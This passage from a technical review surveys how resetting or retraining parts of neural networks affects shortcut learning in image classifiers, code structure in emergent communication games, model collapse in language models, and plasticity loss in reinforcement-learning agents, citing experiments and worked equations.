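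Izmailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on photographs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With a new last layer trained on balanced data, the two networks scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had evidently improved how the network weighted its features far more than the features themselves. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the cue from the extractor's features. Training on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be predicted, but training on CelebA made gender harder to predict in many networks.

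### Whether the shortcut leaves the model

Deep feature reweighting freezes the extractor, so the cue's features remain there, but the new last layer can use them differently or ignore them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines whether the new layer still relies on them, using Waterbirds and photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions in the skin collection have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images so that the validation and test sets would include this missing group.

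| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.56% | 95.56% |
| Landbird on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.53% | 95.07% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

On Waterbirds, the method again raised accuracy on the worst group, from 72.86% to 92.55%. On the skin images, accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84% for the group that was worst before retraining. Benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, at 77.72%, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by about 13 points, not 21.

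The skin results also cast doubt on whether the patch caused most of the original errors. If the network had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, adding one to malignant images should have lowered accuracy on them, but accuracy was almost the same with and without the patch. A simpler explanation is that the training set had 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones. Retraining on equal numbers would make the network more likely to answer "malignant", which would also explain its lower accuracy on benign lesions afterward.

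Le and colleagues found that the new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features for skin images and 65% for Waterbirds. They also mapped the image regions that activate individual neurons. The new layer had given zero weight to some neurons that respond to the patch and kept some that respond to the lesion. It had also kept neurons that can respond to either. These respond to the lesion when it appears alone but to the patch when there is one. A last layer cannot separate two signals that reach it through a single neuron, so the researchers concluded that the method reduces the influence of the shortcut without eliminating it. Their evidence is a set of example images from one dataset, and they caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

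### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If part of the shortcut lies in earlier layers, a designer needs to know which ones. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks side by side from the same starting weights, one on clean images, in which the cue is random, and the other on skewed images, in which the cue almost always matches the answer. They divided each network into six blocks, the sixth being the last layer, and built hybrids that share their early blocks with one network while their later blocks train on the other kind of data. They then tested all the networks on clean images, so any extra error came from the shortcut.

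The hybrids measure two things. "Encoding" is the extent to which early blocks trained on skewed images make later blocks rely on the cue. "Forgetting" is the extent to which those early blocks lose the real feature, so that later blocks do badly even when they train on clean images. In ResNet18 on Waterbirds, the skewed data raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%. The hybrids divided up this increase as follows:

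- With the skewed network's first five blocks and a last layer trained on clean images, 67% of the increase disappeared.
- When the fifth block also trained on clean images, about 96% disappeared.
- With the clean network's first five blocks and a last layer trained on skewed images, only about 0.4% of the increase appeared.

Training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the damage across the three datasets and four kinds of network. This is consistent with the success of deep feature reweighting, and the remaining damage is consistent with its limits. The more surprising third result is that a last layer hardly picks up the shortcut from skewed data if the features beneath it are clean. In the worked example, a clean extractor does not produce a background feature of comparable strength.

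No single block accounted for the shortcut, and its location varied with the cue. The networks tended to encode a digit stamped in the corner of an image in their earlier or middle blocks, whereas about 60% of the encoding of gender in CelebA took place in the block just before the last layer. Resetting the later layers might therefore affect the gender cue but miss much of the stamped digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and kind of network.

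Useful features can also disappear before they reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) let the new classifier use features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.99% to 88.59% on CelebA and from 67.31% to 69.69% on a set of skin images, though the skin-image gain is no larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.76% to 90.85%. When the researchers selected features using unbalanced data, more of the selected features came from the lower layers, which they attribute to strong misleading cues there.

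### Restoring a shortcut after its removal

A cue that remains in the extractor might become active again. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, propose a way to check this without any retraining:

1. Find the cue's direction. Within each class, such as blond people, compare the average features of images with one value of the cue and with the other. This gives a direction in feature space that separates, for example, blond men from blond women.
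2. Discard unreliable directions, those that barely separate the two groups or that rest on fewer than 20 images in either.
3. Amplify what each test image already has of the cue, and let the unchanged last layer classify the result.

If h is the image's features, μ the average for its class and P the projection onto the cue's direction, the amplified features are

h′ = h + β·P(h − μ).

With the default β = 2, the image's deviation from its class average along that direction triples. The next table shows worst-group accuracy before the test, with the points lost in the test in brackets. SpuCoDogs contains images of small dogs, mostly indoors, and big dogs, mostly outdoors. The last row shows a network trained in full on balanced data, starting from ImageNet weights.

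| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% (7.3) | 36.7% (22.8) | 33.4% (31.4) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 81.3% (9.2) | 81.7% (24.5) | 86.0% (11.4) |
| Whole network on balanced data | 50.3% (3.0) | 80.6% (2.7) | 77.4% (2.2) |

On CelebA, the network with a new last layer lost as much as an untreated one. Its largest loss, 31.8 points, came on skin images to which Lu and Ji had added date stamps, mostly on melanomas. Disturbing the features in random directions caused an average loss of at most 0.1 points, so the damage depends on the direction. Training the whole network on balanced data gave much better protection, but on Waterbirds that network was far less accurate to begin with.

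The Waterbirds results need particular caution. Ordinary training scored 11.8% in the worst group, compared with more than 70% in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Le and colleagues. The paper also reports that, after restoration, the reweighted network wrongly followed the background on about 55% of the images where bird and background disagree, a rise of 38.2 points. With only two classes, that would put worst-group accuracy at 45% or less, which is incompatible with the 72% implied by a loss of 9.2 points.

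The size of the effect also depends on how much of the overlap between the cue's direction and the direction that separates the classes is removed in the first step. The default is half. On CelebA, the average loss across the methods that Lu and Ji audited was 38.7 points when they removed none of the overlap, 32.2 with the default and 1.9 when they removed all of it. They regard the default as a compromise, since full removal also discards some of the shortcut. But part of the loss may come from distorting information about hair colour itself. One piece of evidence against this is that amplifying the class direction alone lowered accuracy but produced hardly any additional errors in favour of the cue.

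## Replacing agents in communication games

The classifiers discussed so far relearned from fixed sets of labelled images. In a communication game, two agents learn from each other, so resetting one also changes what the other learns from. Researchers who use these games to study how languages evolve have found that replacing agents makes the codes the agents invent more regular. Regular codes also work better for things the agents have never discussed. It is less clear whether replacement helps when the easiest thing to learn is a shortcut.

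### Why a code without reusable parts is brittle

The game is named after the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees a target object and sends a short message made of symbols that have no meaning at first. A receiver sees the message and must pick the target from several candidate objects. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picks correctly. They are neural networks that learn from this reward, so any code that distinguishes the objects works equally well during training.

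Zhou and colleagues print two codes, designed by Fushan Li and Michael Bowling, for 32 objects with four shapes and eight colours. Here are four of the entries:

| Object | Structured code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle | bc | ys |
| Black square | bs | ga |
| Blue circle | lc | gc |
| Blue square | ls | la |

In the structured code, the first symbol stands for the colour and the second for the shape. Two agents that have never discussed a blue square can work out "ls" from "lc" and "bs". With the arbitrary code, they could not work out "la" from the other three messages. Researchers call structured codes compositional and arbitrary ones holistic.

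Like a shortcut, a holistic code therefore earns full reward in training and fails on new combinations. The cause is different, though, because the agents have memorised a message for each object rather than relied on a misleading cue like the water behind a duck. So results from these games are more direct evidence about memorising than about shortcuts.

Agents are very unlikely to find a compositional code by chance. Suppose there are 64 objects, each with two attributes that can take eight values, and each message is two symbols from an alphabet of eight. The formulas in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) give 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, codes in which every object has its own message. Only 2 × (8!)², or about 3.3 billion, of these are compositional.

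The usual measure of structure is topographic similarity, written ρ. It is the correlation, over pairs of objects, between how different the objects are and how different their messages are:

ρ = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ),

where xᵢ is an object and mᵢ its message. Take a code with the messages aa for a blue box, ba for a red box, ab for a blue circle and bb for a red circle. Count the attributes in which two objects differ and the positions in which their messages differ. The two numbers are the same for all six pairs, so ρ = 1. Now swap the messages for the two boxes. The two pairs of objects that differ in both colour and shape then have messages that differ in only one position, and ρ drops to −0.5. (Ren and colleagues list 0.5 for this code, which is the result if each object is also paired with itself.)

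A code can have a high ρ without being useful. A code that uses one message for several objects can score higher than a holistic code that gives each object its own message, so researchers also need to check how often the receiver picks the right object.

### Resetting the receiver

Li and Bowling proposed the simplest form of replacement in 2019. Zhou and colleagues, who reran it, describe the procedure as follows:

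1. Train the sender and receiver together, for 6,000 iterations in the rerun.
2. Give the receiver new random weights and leave the sender as it is.
3. Train both again, and repeat for 50 generations.

Li and Bowling found that a new receiver learns a compositional code faster than an arbitrary one. They argued that a sender that has to teach one new receiver after another should drift towards a code that is easy to teach, because it earns little reward until each receiver understands its messages. Topographic similarity ended up higher with resets than without them.

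The sender, which produces the code, keeps all its weights under this scheme. Any habits it formed early on therefore persist through every reset, and only pressure from new receivers can change them.

### Interacting, transmitting and imitating

Iterated learning replaces the sender as well. The term comes from research on human language, where it means a chain in which each new learner is taught from the output of the one before it. Ren and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Each generation has these steps:

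1. **Reset.** Both agents get new random weights.
2. **Imitate.** The new sender trains on a list of objects and messages from the previous sender. The new receiver then practises with the new sender for a short time.
3. **Interact.** The two agents play the game together, and both learn from the reward.
4. **Transmit.** The sender names the objects once more, and its messages become the list for the next generation.

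In the first generation, the list is random. After that, the old code survives only in the list. The bottleneck is that the new sender trains on the list too briefly to copy the code perfectly. In the original research on iterated learning, the bottleneck was that a learner saw only some of its predecessor's examples. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, point out that most neural versions instead limit how much the learner can extract from the examples.

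The bottleneck works because networks learn regular codes faster than irregular ones. When Ren and colleagues trained a new sender on a code with low topographic similarity, the sender's own code was at first more structured than the one it was copying. The extra structure disappeared as the sender learned the irregular messages. Stopping training early preserves some of that structure for the next generation.

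The imitation step can therefore be too short or too long. With 100 rounds of imitation, agents in the last ten of 80 generations had an average ρ of 0.203 and picked the right object 29% of the time, because new agents learned too little of the old code. With 2,000 rounds, ρ was 0.936 and success was 95%. With 8,000 rounds, success was still 95% but ρ fell to 0.837, because the new senders copied more of the irregular messages.

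Ren and colleagues also tested the agents on objects left out of training. The table shows how often the receiver picked the right object.

| Agents reset in each generation | 8 objects left out | 16 left out | 32 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Receiver only | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Sender only | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

Every version succeeded at least 94% of the time on the training objects, so the training score would not have revealed a difference that reached 71 points on new objects. This is a clearer success for resets than most of the image experiments, because the agents that were never reset had the same objects to learn from.

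Resetting only the receiver barely improved success on new objects, even though it raised topographic similarity (ρ) above that of agents without resets. Across many settings of the full method, however, ρ and success on new objects were strongly correlated (0.928). Apparently, a large increase in structure usually improves performance under new conditions, but a modest one may not.

### Partial resets of both agents

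Zhou and colleagues regard the receiver reset as unbalanced forgetting, because it resets the agent that reads the code but not the one that writes it. Their alternative, partial balanced forgetting, gives 90% of the weights in both the sender and the receiver new random values after each generation. The same weights are reset every time, chosen by their size at the start of training. There is no imitation step, so the agents can retain their code only in the remaining 10% of the weights.

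As with the image classifiers, they first checked whether damaging the weights would erase what they wanted to remove, in this case the arbitrary code. They trained a sender to use the compositional code for half of the 32 objects and the arbitrary code for the other half. All four kinds of damage they tried lowered accuracy more on the half with the arbitrary code.

In the full game, partial balanced forgetting led to much higher topographic similarity than resetting only the receiver or resetting nothing. The partial resets came every 3,000 iterations for 100 generations, so total training matched the rerun of Li and Bowling's method. Zhou and colleagues report that the advantage was still large with 50 generations. But they trained on all 32 objects, so the experiment measured the code's structure and not how well it worked for new combinations.

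### Ease of teaching or selective forgetting

There are two explanations for the gain from resets. Li and Bowling argue that new receivers reward a sender for being easy to understand. Zhou and colleagues apply their general account of forgetting and relearning to codes, arguing that resets erase a code's irregular parts more than its regular parts.

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence is that partial balanced forgetting did better even though, in their view, it puts no pressure on the sender to be easy to teach. That view is debatable, because a receiver that has lost 90% of its weights has to relearn most of the code, and a sender with regular messages would presumably still get its reward sooner. The results on new objects support the narrower claim that forgetting in the sender matters, since resetting only the sender did far better than resetting only the receiver. But the reset senders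 also had a list of messages to imitate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forgetting.

The two groups also disagree about which step of iterated learning creates the structure. Ren and colleagues credit imitation. They argue that the game removes ambiguous codes but doesn't select for structured ones among the rest. Zhou and colleagues tracked ρ through both steps and found that it rose above the previous generation's level mostly during the game. With the best settings, the new sender's ρ didn't need to exceed its predecessor's by the end of imitation. They also examined which symbols the sender used for each attribute, and found that regular pairings recurred across generations and grew stronger, while irregular ones changed and weakened.

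Both explanations depend on networks finding regular codes easier to learn or harder to lose. If regular codes win out because they are easier to teach, supplying new receivers should be enough, but if they win out through selective forgetting, the designer has to find a reset that most damages the unwanted part of the code, wherever it is stored.

### Messages about physical properties

Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, used receiver resets in a harder game. Senders watch simulated videos of balls that slide down a ramp and bounce, and a receiver must decide from their two-symbol messages which ball is more elastic and which has more friction. Five of the 25 combinations of elasticity and friction never appear in training. The paper calls its method iterated learning, but it resets three receivers every 40 epochs and leaves the sender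 in place, so it is closer to Li and Bowling's method than to the full cycle.

The paper defines a code as compositional if each symbol mostly encodes a single property. With resets, 43 of 80 runs with two agents (54%) produced a compositional code, compared with 20% of runs without resets. The runs without resets also overfitted, reaching 93.6% accuracy in training but 77.7% on the new combinations.

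The reported 79.3% accuracy on new combinations with resets covers only the 43 compositional runs. The other 37 reached 75.9%, so the average over all 80 is about 77.7%, the same as without resets. (Another table in the paper lists the average as 76.7%.) Resets made structured codes more common but did not improve average accuracy on new combinations.

Adding agents had a much larger effect. With four agents, each watching a different part of the video, all 80 runs produced a compositional code, and accuracy on new combinations averaged 98.3%. A control with two agents and longer messages reached 87.1%, so the extra symbols alone didn't account for the improvement. Every run in this comparison used receiver resets, so it doesn't show whether four agents would have needed them.

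Kaszyński also tested directly which parts of a message the receiver used. A sender with a compositional code stayed fixed while a new receiver learned to compare the elasticity of one ball with the friction of the other. Blanking out the two symbols that mattered for this question lowered accuracy by 14.7 and 15.2 points, compared with 0.4 and 2.9 points for the two irrelevant symbols. This is the same sort of evidence as moving the coin in CoinRun.

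The approach failed when the task was to name the category of a photograph. The agents memorised a code for each category they had trained on. For new categories, they picked the right candidate out of five only 27.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Iterated learning outside language games

An ordinary network can also be treated as a sender and a receiver. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) splits a network into a backbone (the sender), which turns the input into features, and a head (the receiver), which turns the features into an answer. In each generation, a new backbone first learns to imitate the old one's features, then trains on the real task together with a new head. An added layer, the simplicial embedding, pushes the features towards discrete values, so that they resemble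 a message made of symbols.

The researchers tested this on pictures of coloured shapes in a room, using combinations of colour and size that were absent from training. Neither iterated learning nor the added layer helped by itself, but together they reduced the error substantially. On molecules, most of the gain came from the layer. When predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, a standard network scored 76.3 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfection 100. Adding the layer raised the score to 78.4, and adding iterated learning as well raised it to 79.1.

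The 2023 paper gives the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. It places such shortcuts at an early stage of a "ladder", where a network's features still include irrelevant details of the input. For that stage, it lists three remedies: training objectives that discard irrelevant information, altered copies of the images, and additional training tasks. Iterated learning belongs to a later stage and is meant to give features already free of such details a structure with reusable parts.

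The paper's theory also assumes that relevant and irrelevant factors are independent in the training data, which is not true of Waterbirds. The theory therefore does not cover the situation in which a shortcut would form, and the experiments on shapes and molecules do not measure reliance on a known shortcut.

There is even some reason to expect harm. The paper explains the benefit of imitation with the example of a blue apple. Apples are rarely blue, so the old backbone encodes this one's colour inconsistently. The new backbone learns most readily from the answers that match the code for other blue things, and so comes to use that code for the apple too. For colours, this is an improvement. But if a backbone had learned that land means "landbird", the same process could lead its replacement to treat the few waterbirds on land as landbirds.

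### What a chain of learners converges to

Iterated learning favours whatever new learners pick up easily. A 2007 result by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, summarised in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), describes this process for chains of learners that follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to every hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates the prior on data from its predecessor to get the posterior, then produces data for its successor. If every learner picks its hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, whatever the first learner believed.

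Suppose there are just two hypotheses, the correct rule and a shortcut, and the learners' prior gives the shortcut a probability of 0.7. Each learner sees a single observation, which fits its predecessor's rule with probability 0.8 and the other rule with probability 0.2. The posterior probability of the shortcut is then

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903 after an observation that fits the shortcut,
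0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368 after one that fits the correct rule.

If the predecessor has the correct rule, the next learner adopts the shortcut with probability 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.903 = 0.475. If the predecessor has the shortcut, the probability is 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. Writing pₙ for the probability that learner n has the shortcut,

pₙ₊₁ = 0.475 (1 − pₙ) + 0.796 pₙ.

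The first teacher has the correct rule, so p₀ = 0.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shortcut | 0 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.677 | 0.7 |

If a chain starts with the shortcut, the probability of the shortcut falls from 1 to 0.796 in one generation and also tends to 0.7. More data per generation slow this convergence but don't change the limit. With five observations per generation instead of one, a chain that starts without the shortcut reaches a probability of 0.144 after one generation and 0.348 after three.

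The result depends on how learners choose. If they always took the more probable hypothesis, each would copy whatever its single observation suggested, and the chain would settle at 0.5. If the prior on the shortcut were above 0.8, they would choose the shortcut whatever they saw. Neural networks do not exactly pick the most probable hypothesis or sample from a posterior, and Guo and colleagues note that nobody has established when ordinary training comes close to sampling.

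Still, the example explains why replacement can work so well in the Lewis game and be useless or harmful elsewhere. New networks learn compositional codes more easily than arbitrary ones, so each generation is biased toward the kind of code the designer wants. Where the shortcut is easier to learn, as the background in Waterbirds seems to be, each new learner brings back the unwanted bias. A chain of learners can then lose a correct rule that its first member had.

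### Adding a test of the real task

The Bayesian learners see only their predecessor's output. Testing them on the real task changes the limit. Suppose an examiner tests each new learner on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A learner with the correct rule always passes, and one with the shortcut passes one time in ten. The examiner replaces any learner that fails with another that sees the same observation. This has the same effect as cutting the shortcut's prior weight from 0.7 to 0.07 while leaving the correct rule's at 0.3, so the share of learners with the shortcut tends to 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19. If both kinds of learner passed equally often, the share would still tend to 0.7.

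Guo and colleagues tried something similar with language models. Models that train on their own output over several generations tend to lose rare words and constructions and produce increasingly uniform text, which is called model collapse. The researchers ran ten generations with two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on them, so only the text carried over between generations.

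They compared three ways of choosing that text. One chain kept all of it, and another kept a random 70%. The third kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. A larger language model did the scoring. To measure structure, the researchers adapted topographic similarity to sentences, comparing differences in meaning with differences in grammatical form. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

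| Text kept | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | Close to the unfiltered chain | 0.33 |
| Best 70% by task score | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a useful filter, structure rose for a few generations and then fell below its starting point. The random filter made no significant difference, so discarding text did not help by itself. Accuracy on a separate test of new sentence structures also rose in the unfiltered chain, from 34% to 39%, and then fell to 21%. With the task-based filter, it ended at 41%.

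Another chain started from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Its structure score fell from 0.52 to 0.33, close to the final 0.31 of the chain that started from ordinary text. This is the expected result if the models' own biases determine the outcome, as in the Bayesian chain, but ten generations of two models cannot establish a limit.

The task-based filter did not fully protect exceptions. Over ten generations, irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% without the filter and by 15.3% with it. Without the filter, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation. A passage containing "wringed" can still be summarized and used to answer questions. Likewise, a filter meant to stop a shortcut would have to include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

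## Resetting reinforcement-learning agents that keep their experience

If a designer resets a reinforcement-learning agent's network but keeps its replay buffer, the new network trains on experience that the old one collected. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents often earned more reward when they were reset this way at regular intervals. They wanted to counter what they called the primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms the rest of its learning. Such overfitting can do more damage to an agent than to an image classifier, because an agent collects its own data. If it behaves badly early on, it sees little that could teach it to behave better.

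### Too much training on too little experience

Many of the experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies. It trains a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward. By default, SAC updates its networks once per environment step.

In the heavy-priming experiment, the task was to make a four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 data points, and the researchers then updated it 100,000 times on those points alone before letting normal training resume. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. (A transition is the record of one step: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.)

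Nobody would train an agent like this in practice, so a second experiment used a milder version of the problem. An SAC agent with nine updates per step did poorly on the same task. The researchers gave its replay buffer to an agent with new random weights and the same settings, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them. Making nine updates per step did not harm the new agent, presumably because it started with a large and varied buffer.

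### The reset procedure and its results

The remedy is to give some or all layers of the agent's networks new random weights at fixed intervals and continue training with the buffer intact. Nikishin and colleagues tested this on three algorithms. SPR plays the 26 Atari games in the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only 100,000 steps of play per game. SAC controls simulated bodies using direct measurements of them, and DrQ does so using images.

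| Algorithm | What the reset erases | Interval | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of five layers | 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last three of seven layers | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance; on the control tasks, the maximum is 1,000. Each score is the algorithm's best across several settings. The 95% confidence intervals with and without resets overlap for SAC but not for SPR or DrQ.

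The interquartile mean matters here because a few extreme results can dominate an ordinary mean. Resets raised SPR's ordinary mean on Atari from 0.578 to 0.911, but more than half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down, where the score went from about 8,900 to 60,200. Resets raised the score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in 8, including Pong, where it fell from 2.1 to −9.0.

How much of the network to reset depended on the task. Resetting all of SPR's network noticeably hurt performance. The researchers attribute this to how much of an Atari agent's knowledge is in its features. SAC receives its measurements directly and has a shallow network, so it could relearn everything. Resetting the optimiser's records made almost no difference.

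Returning DrQ's layers to their exact starting weights worked almost as well as giving them new random weights. The agents therefore seem to have benefited simply from losing what they had learned, whereas Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers needed different random weights each time.

### Why resets help most at high replay ratios

The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes for each step in its environment. A high ratio extracts more learning from each step, which is useful when steps are slow or expensive, but it also means much more training on the earliest data. Suppose the agent keeps all its transitions and draws B of them at random for each update. With a replay ratio of R, a transition stored at step t will have served in about

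R · B · ln(T / t)

updates by step T. In a run of a million steps, the logarithm is 6.9 for a transition from step 1,000 and 0.69 for one from step 500,000. The agent therefore uses the early transition ten times as often. Raising R leaves this proportion unchanged, but it multiplies the training the agent does early on, when its buffer contains little else.

The next table shows how SAC's score changed with the replay ratio, with the other settings fixed.

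| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score, but much of that difference came from the decline of the agent without resets. The gain over the best score without resets was about 30%. At one update per step, the agent did worse with resets, though the confidence intervals overlap. Resets helped mainly by letting the agent reuse its data heavily without breaking down.

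*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), concludes that a high replay ratio amplifies the breakdown. A high ratio is probably not the root cause, since the survey reports that standard agents also lose plasticity at ordinary replay ratios, for example on the Atari games Phoenix and Space Invaders.

### What the agent has to keep

When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's replay buffer at each reset, performance suffered badly, and the agent had to learn almost from scratch each time. With the buffer intact, performance still dropped sharply right after each reset, but agents usually regained their old level within a few thousand steps. The researchers suggest that the buffer serves as a model of the world, so the agent keeps its knowledge of the world when a reset erases its learned behavior.

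*AltNet* (2025) provides further evidence from a method that alternates between networks that share one replay buffer and are reset in turn. Reducing the buffer's capacity from a million transitions to 400,000, with the oldest discarded first, noticeably lowered performance. Klein and colleagues consider full resets practical mainly for algorithms with a replay buffer, because an agent without one risks permanently losing what it has learned.

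Resetting an agent's network but keeping its experience is a literal form of constrained amnesia. Keeping the experience also limits what the reset can achieve, because the new network can still learn any misleading pattern in it.

### Early overfitting or lost plasticity

Nikishin and colleagues explained the primacy bias as overfitting: the network fits its first experiences so closely that it cannot make use of later ones. This explanation is still in use. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), for example, describes the primacy bias as overfitting to earlier experience. According to Klein and colleagues, however, research has moved towards kinds of damage that researchers can measure inside the network:

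- **Dead or dormant neurons.** A dead neuron outputs zero for every input. A dormant one is merely quiet compared with the rest of its layer. Its score is its average absolute output divided by the average for the layer, and it counts as dormant if the score is below a chosen threshold.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights make the error change more abruptly as training adjusts them, so updates become less stable.
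- **Collapsing features.** The network represents different situations by increasingly similar features, which makes it hard to assign them different values. The usual measure is effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe nearly all the variation in the features.

On this account, the agent's moving targets matter more than the order of the data. The policy changes, so the data change, and the critic trains on its own changing estimates. The network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. But the term "lost plasticity" doesn't identify a single cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that dead neurons, growing weights and collapsing features do not always occur together, and Klein and colleagues say the causal relationship between dead neurons and collapsing features remains unclear.

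Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, challenged the overfitting explanation more directly. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a finger spins an object, with 1,000 samples and up to 100,000 updates. More priming delayed learning, but it did not make learning impossible, although some agents stayed stuck. The researchers traced the delay to the critic, which learns by moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards

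r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Since the reward on these tasks is at most 1 per step, no true value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. During priming, however, the estimates grew to extreme levels. The likely reason is that the critic overestimated actions that were missing from the data and then trained on its own overestimates.

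The critic's estimates were wrong even for data it had already seen, which overfitting alone would not explain. Hussing and colleagues therefore tried a remedy that involves no forgetting. They rescaled the critic's features x to length one, x / ‖x‖, before its last layer. Primed agents with this change started learning immediately. Across 15 control tasks, agents with rescaling and 8 updates per step scored about as well on average as agents with resets and 32 updates per step. A reset is of little use if the agent has not yet gathered any experience worth relearning from. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, agents with resets alone did no better than random behaviour, while agents with rescaling learned well.

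Runaway estimates are also only part of the explanation. At 32 updates per step, agents with both rescaling and resets had the best average scores. Hussing and colleagues suspect that resets also help agents explore by changing which actions the critic overrates or underrates.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, compared the explanations by adding random noise to what SAC agents observed. Such noise should average out over training, but an agent that relies too heavily on its early samples would learn from the particular errors in them. If so, resets should help more as the noise increases. Averaged over three tasks, they did. The researchers also tested plasticity throughout training by setting the critic a small artificial learning task and measuring

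(error before − error after) / error before.

On the running task for a four-legged robot, most agents that failed to improve had lost nearly all their plasticity by this measure. But on the easiest task, agents with more plasticity tended to score slightly lower. In the worst failures, the critic's estimates had diverged, and Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping these estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. They did not directly test whether early noise had misled the agents.

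Early data can also have a lasting effect. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers first on randomly labelled images, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks ended up much less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with the correct labels, but very large networks were almost unaffected. The researchers say a difference in plasticity does not explain this gap. Small networks reused more of the neurons that had responded most strongly to the early images, so they may have had less room to learn something different. In language models, mixing some of the later data into early training reduced a similar effect without a reset.

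### More selective resets

If only parts of a network are damaged, a designer can try to repair just those parts. ReDo, a 2023 method, regularly checks for dormant neurons, gives their incoming weights new random values and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Klein and colleagues report that on tasks with severe plasticity loss, selective methods like this do substantially better than resetting entire layers, though no single method is best everywhere.

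*PRIME* (2026) objects that ReDo can reset a dormant neuron that training is about to bring back into use. It describes a newer method, ReSiN, which resets a neuron only if its output and its training signal are both close to zero. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), which deals with agents whose environment changes during training, covers neurons that are always on as well as dormant ones. A neuron that is always on just passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it no longer helps the network respond differently to different situations.

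*FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to reinitialise weights that explicitly balances what the network keeps against its ability to learn. It compares this method with a full reset, Shrink & Perturb and plasticity injection, starting each from the same trained network and buffer. At high replay ratios, FIRE matched or outperformed the others.

These methods have developed faster than the theory behind them. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that ReDo and a related method that selects neurons by their gradients work in practice but do not explain why networks lose plasticity.

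### What the explanations predict about shortcuts
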